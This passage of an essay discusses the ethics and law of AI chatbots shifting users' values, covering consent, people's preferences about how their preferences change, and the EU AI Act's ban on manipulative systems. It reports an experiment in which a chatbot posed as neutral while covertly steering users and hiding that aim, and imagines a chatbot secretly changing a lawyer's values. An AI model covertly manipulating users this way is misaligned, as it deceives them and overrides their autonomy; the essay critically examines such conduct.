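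Intent matters more. A company could have its chatbot argue for the causes it favours, or sell that service to a political party. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the makers of the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. A newspaper owner can do that too, but his readers generally know which side his paper is on.

Concealment seems hardest to excuse. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot's instructions described it as having a neutral position, but also gave it a direction to push people in and told it not to reveal that direction. A friend who did this would be deceiving you, however good her arguments. Outside an approved experiment, a company that wants to change users' values in this way should need their specific consent, just as a doctor would. Requiring specific consent seems too much for unintended side effects, such as the brief shift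 towards personal success. A plain warning and regular testing would be more proportionate, at least while the evidence shows that such effects fade.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Asking for consent before every conversation would be tedious, so it may be better to ask people once, in general terms, what sort of influence they welcome. Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong proposed something similar in *Recognising the Importance of Preference Change* (2022). They want researchers and designers to take account of people's preferences about how their preferences change, which would help to separate permissible influence from manipulation.

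Such a preference differs from an ordinary second-order desire because it can be about how a person's values change, as well as what they become. The lawyer, who wants to be kinder, might be happy for a chatbot to argue her into it or remind her of trainees she has upset, but not to flatter her into it. Someone else might welcome challenges to his opinions about economics but want his religion left alone. In the last section's examples, such preferences would let an AI trainer nudge Diana off the couch, if she had asked it to, while a news app kept conspiracy theories away from Bob.

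The proposal respects people who have thought about the matter, but most people have not. A system that inferred their wishes from their behaviour might already have influenced that behaviour. A chatbot could also make a user more trusting, and she might then loosen her settings, just as she might loosen a limit on influence. A week's delay before any looser setting took effect would help if the shift was temporary, but not if it was gradual.

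The slave trader is a problem here too, because he would tell the chatbot never to question slavery. If it followed his instruction, he would miss the best conversation he could have. Perhaps it should follow the instruction anyway, as a guest might agree not to discuss politics at dinner, and leave the arguing to people who haven't agreed to avoid the subject. But then his preferences would deserve respect only as limits on what the chatbot may do to him, not as a guide to which changes would be good.

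### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. And that decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways.

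The ban would apply to a chatbot that deceived a lonely man into handing over his savings, even if the company had not intended the harm. According to the Act's preamble, the ban is not meant to cover ordinary lawful advertising, or psychological treatment carried out to medical standards with the patient's explicit consent. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That disclosure does not tell users how the AI may change their priorities.

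None of the shifts in these experiments would clearly fall under the ban. The chatbot in Hong Kong was deceptive enough, but giving a lower rating to a teacher with a ruler is not a harmful decision. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested were instructed to leave the decision to the user, so their techniques were hardly purposefully manipulative. The ban targets distorted behaviour and the resulting harm, so a change of values counts only if it leads to both.

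Suppose a chatbot secretly and deceptively made the lawyer more compassionate, and she gave up her partnership, which she would not otherwise have done. A court would then have to consider whether she had suffered significant harm. A year earlier, she would have counted the loss of her career as a harm, but in court she would say that she had never been happier.
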